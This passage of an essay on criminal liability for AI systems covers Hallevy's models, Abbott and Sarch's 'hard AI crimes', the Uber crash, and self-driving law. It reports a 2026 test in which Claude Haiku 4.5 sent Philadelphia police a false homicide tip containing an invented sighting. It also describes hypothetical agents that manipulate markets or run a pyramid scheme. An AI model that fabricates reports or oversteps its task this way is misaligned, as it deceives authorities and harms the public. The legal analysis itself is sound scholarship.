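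By his 2015 book, Hallevy had concluded that retribution and deterrence have no effect on a machine, though they may still be worthwhile for the humans who took part in the offence. He thinks rehabilitation can work, because further machine learning may lead the system to better decisions. Incapacitation, which means depriving an offender of the ability to offend again, is his last resort for systems that cannot change through learning. Giannini lists the suspended sentence among the punishments that Hallevy adapts for AI systems in the same book. This fits badly with Hallevy's view of deterrence, because a suspended sentence works by threatening offenders with prison if they reoffend.

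The remaining purposes of punishment create a bigger problem, because an owner can quickly retrain a dangerous system or switch it off without proving what it knew or intended. A trial would add condemnation, but Hallevy has conceded that retribution serves no purpose against a machine. He could borrow Hu's argument that condemnation is for the community's benefit, but he would then need a justification for punishment that his own theory leaves out.

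Gless and colleagues doubt that a sentence would be punishment from the robot's point of view. Its owner or a compensation fund would have to pay any fine. Destroying the robot might look like an execution, but the effect is not comparable if the robot has no will to live. They argue that robots cannot connect what people do to them with their own earlier fault. Fines on companies do not have this problem because lawmakers aim them at shareholders, members and managers, who can make the connection. Today's agents can explain the concept of punishment well enough that the claim that machines cannot understand it looks weaker than it did in 2016, but being able to explain punishment does not mean they can suffer from it.

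Hallevy may underrate deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, describe an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They accept that it may be impossible to blame such an agent in any meaningful way, but argue that sanctions can deter it if it treats them as costs. They would place these sanctions outside criminal law, which seems right, because sanctions of this kind need no finding of guilt. If they deter the machine, there is less reason to convict it. In *Crimes without criminals* (2025), Nerantzi and Sartor write that AI systems' capacity for intentional action is expanding, which they think makes crimes without a guilty human more likely. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, also reject punishing AI systems, after building a theoretical case for it.

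A court would also have to decide what to punish. Hallevy notes that a criminal record can work for an AI system only if the authorities can identify it exactly. That was easy with a robot fixed to a factory floor. But an AI agent in 2026 may be one of thousands of copies of the same model running at once, and the copy that committed the fraud may have stopped running when its task ended. Deleting that copy would achieve nothing, while deleting the model would stop the fraud but also shut down every copy doing unrelated work, such as drafting a letter or checking a tax return.

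## Do the three models settle who answers for autonomous systems today?

If courts will not convict machines, Hallevy's other two models have to cover every crime an AI system seems to commit. They probably cover most. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch expect almost all such crimes to trace back to a person at fault. They focus on the exceptions, which they call hard AI crimes, where a machine does what would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person acted with criminal fault.

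### Crimes with nobody to convict

The Random Darknet Shopper, the art project that bought ecstasy, was an easy case because the artists had sent it to an illegal market and could foresee that it might buy illegal goods. It also bought a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to spark public debate, and the authorities later returned everything except the drugs.

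Abbott and Sarch change the facts so that nobody is at fault. Harvard uses a program to buy class materials for new students. The program reads students' online discussions of engineering projects, learns from them to buy radioactive material on the dark web, and has it shipped to student housing, where it kills students. The programmers had lawful aims, and both they and Harvard took reasonable care.

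The perpetration-via-another model does not apply here because nobody intended the purchase. The natural-probable-consequence model does not apply either, because no reasonable person would have foreseen the purchase and nobody was already committing a crime that could have led to it. The program is the only one of Hallevy's possible defendants left.

A crime can also be hard when people did make mistakes. Thousands of volunteers may have written the software over many years, making it impractical to trace the harm to any of them. Or several people may each have been careless in ways too trivial to punish, but that together caused serious harm. Abbott and Sarch don't want the police to search a company for every momentary lapse of attention whenever its software causes harm. They therefore think a decent legal system will deliberately leave some of these gaps open.

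They first make the best case they can for convicting the program. Destroying a valuable system would cost its developers, owners and users money, giving them a reason to be more careful. A conviction would also express official condemnation of what happened to the victims. It would not be unfair to the program, which has no experiences and no welfare.

The program's lack of a guilty mind is the main obstacle, and they suggest three ways around it:

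- A court could treat the program like a company and attribute its developers' or users' mental states to it, though in a hard AI crime none of them has a guilty one.
- A legislature could create strict liability offences for AI systems. US law requires a voluntary act even for these, but legislators could impose a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms and punish the failure to do so.
- Courts could define mental states for machines. A self-driving car would intend to hit a pedestrian if it looked for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusted its driving accordingly. A system would know a fact if it behaved as though the fact were practically certain, for example by confirming it when asked.

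The proposed test for intention improves on Hallevy's presumption about foreseen results because it separates aiming at a result from predicting it. Under this test, even if the dam program predicts that the campsite will flood, it does not intend the flood unless it also steers towards it.

Abbott and Sarch still conclude that punishing AI systems would be a mistake. Legislators would have to give AI systems some form of legal personality, and somebody would have to work out the new mental states in detail. People might come to expect human judgement from machines that lack it. Giving AI systems legal duties might lead to giving them rights, as happened with US companies, which now have constitutional protection for political spending. Convicting things that nobody can blame might also weaken the message that a conviction sends.

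They prefer modest changes to the law that applies to people. New offences could cover reckless uses of AI and failures to design, test and monitor it responsibly. Each AI system would also have a "Responsible Person". For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer, then the user. A Responsible Person who negligently failed to supervise the system would commit a crime. Victims could sue that person or claim from a fund paid for by a tax on AI, much as a US fund compensates people injured by vaccines.

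This would not fully solve the problem of the Harvard program. A negligent Responsible Person would be guilty of poor supervision, not of killing the students, while a careful one would be guilty of nothing and the families would receive only compensation. Abbott and Sarch could fix this by making the Responsible Person strictly liable, but they have serious reservations about punishing people who did nothing wrong. In 2019 they knew of no high-profile hard AI crime that might justify it.

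They agree with Hallevy that criminal law could, in principle, treat a machine as guilty, and that the comparison with companies helps to show how. They disagree that it already does so, because they think punishing AI would require radical legal changes. They also reject his claim that there is no reason to withhold liability once a system meets every element of an offence, since they consider a less disruptive way to get similar benefits a good reason.

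### What authorities have done

Prosecutors had to choose between possible defendants after a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

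In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness but not a death.

Ordinary negligence, the main basis for liability in Hallevy's second model, was enough to charge a person, so nobody had to decide whether the car had acted or what it knew. But the model gives little guidance on how to divide the blame between a driver who looked away and a company whose design depended on the driver always paying attention.

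In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a taxi run by the self-driving car company Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because, unlike in Vasquez's case, there was no human driver. A California law passed in 2024 lets police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from July 2026. Kingston's suggestion that the driving software itself might be guilty of speeding has so far not become law.

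The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in moving responsibility away from the person in the car. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, that person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company answers for the driving instead, mainly to a regulator that can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. The company's role is close to that of a Responsible Person, and its liability does not depend on a theory of what the car intended.

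No country is known to treat an AI system as an offender. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) says that AI is still mere property under current law, and cites a 2022 Idaho statute and a 2024 Utah statute that deny AI personhood. Courts in those two states could hardly read the word "person" in a criminal statute to include an AI system, so the direct liability model would probably need new legislation there.

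Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The rule concerns claims for compensation, so a prosecutor must still prove that a human defendant had the required mental state.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

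A small incident in 2026 can illustrate how the three models would apply to an AI agent, though nobody is reported to have faced charges over it.

On 18 July, the AI company Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models it sells. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips, which the model filled in and submitted.

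Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

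The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes the incidents of this kind it has found as having had minimal real-world impact.

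Under the perpetration-via-another model, a prosecutor would have to show that someone intended to send the police false information. The published accounts don't suggest that anybody did. The testers wanted the AI system to perform tasks, but the system itself selected this one.

The natural-probable-consequence model looks more promising at first. A reasonable tester might have foreseen that a model performing invented tasks on random webpages would fill in forms with invented facts, and that some recipients would take them seriously. A false police report was less clearly probable, because few webpages have a form for murder tips.

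A prosecutor would not reach that question, though, because negligence is not enough for the offence. Pennsylvania's law on false reports applies to someone who pretends to give the police information about an offence while *knowing* that they have none. A careless or reckless tester does not meet this requirement. Hallevy's harsher rule for people who planned a different crime does not apply either, since nobody planned one.

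That leaves the model as a possible defendant. It submitted the form, which is enough for Hallevy's external element. It is harder to say whether the model knew that it had no information. If someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether it had ever stood on a Philadelphia street, it would almost certainly say no, so a prosecutor would have some basis for arguing knowledge under Abbott and Sarch's test. A defence lawyer could reply that the model was completing an example it had made up, and may have treated the form as part of the exercise rather than as a message to detectives. The court would also have to accept that an AI system is a "person" under the statute.

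A conviction would have achieved little. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police directed their condemnation at people. Bot Mutiny reports that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Fortune quotes their demand that technology companies stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

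If the model did meet every element, this was a minor hard AI crime. The gap exists because the offence does not cover careless false reports, and for good reason. Witnesses are often mistaken, and fewer would come forward if an honest mistake could make them criminals. A narrower duty would fit the facts better. For example, legislators could require companies to monitor AI systems with live internet access and make it an offence to neglect this duty. The offence would cover a company that overlooked a false tip for two months through serious carelessness, but it would not apply to witnesses.

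### Two proposals for AI agents

Mukherjee and Chang would use the behaviour of AI systems as evidence about people rather than prosecute the systems themselves. They treat how a system pursues goals, how it predicts outcomes and what safeguards it has as proxies for intent, foresight and the standard of care, respectively. Hallevy uses similar features to decide whether the machine is guilty, while they use them to work out which of the people behind it made the choices that led to the harm.

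They add a causal graph that connects the developers, the people who adapted the system, the businesses that deployed it, the users and any other AI systems involved. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other AI systems, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it shows no intent to infringe. A court would use the graph to find out who gave the system the ability to create others and what limits they set.

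This could help where Hallevy's models assume one programmer and one user, and it could have helped to compare Uber's design decisions with Vasquez's inattention. It works best for negligence, because a system's safeguards are good evidence of how careful its makers were. In the Philadelphia case, the list of forbidden actions shows that the testers had thought about harm but had overlooked the need for a rule about forms.

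An agent's criminal goal is weak evidence that its user intended the crime, because the agent may have adopted that goal by departing from what the user wanted. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt of the human's own state of mind. If everyone involved was careful, as in the Harvard example, the evidence would confirm that they should go free.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines AI agents that hire people. In Hallevy's first model, a guilty human uses an innocent machine, and Krook considers the reverse. Suppose a user who wants only lawful profit tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring freelancers online to register a company and organise meetings. A freelancer who does not know what the work is for is an innocent agent, like the nurse with the poisoned syringe.

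Hallevy could combine his models here and treat the AI agent as the offender who acts through the freelancers. Krook rejects this because he thinks AI agents lack the legal personality and intent that guilt requires. He also thinks punishing one is impractical, since a user can start another.

Krook counts the parties across five such scenarios and finds that nine out of twenty would not be liable. This figure overstates the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, counted once in each scenario, and a crime still has an offender if one human is guilty. Krook also relies on the 1985 case of *Chan Wing-siu* for the rule that a user who plans one crime is liable for a more serious one they foresaw as possible. *Jogee* rejected that rule, so his analysis shares a weakness with Hallevy's bank robbery example.

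His reforms go further than Hallevy's second model. Users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would commit a new offence, although he admits that this could criminalize researchers who have good reasons for doing so. Developers would be strictly liable for serious risks to society as a whole. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts can. That would be useful against a company with 2,000 programmers, none of whom intended or foresaw the harm. A company that released an agent without proper testing could be reckless even if no single employee was.

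Krook would also make users and freelancers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. If everybody knew that agents told to make money often broke the law, the user in the pyramid scheme could be guilty without intending any crime. Abbott and Sarch's worry about punishing blameless people applies here too, and the freelancers may have the least control over the agent and the least money to defend themselves. Requiring the risk to be common knowledge makes the rule fairer, but it also makes liability depend on foreseeability again, so the first user whose agent committed a new kind of crime would still not be guilty.
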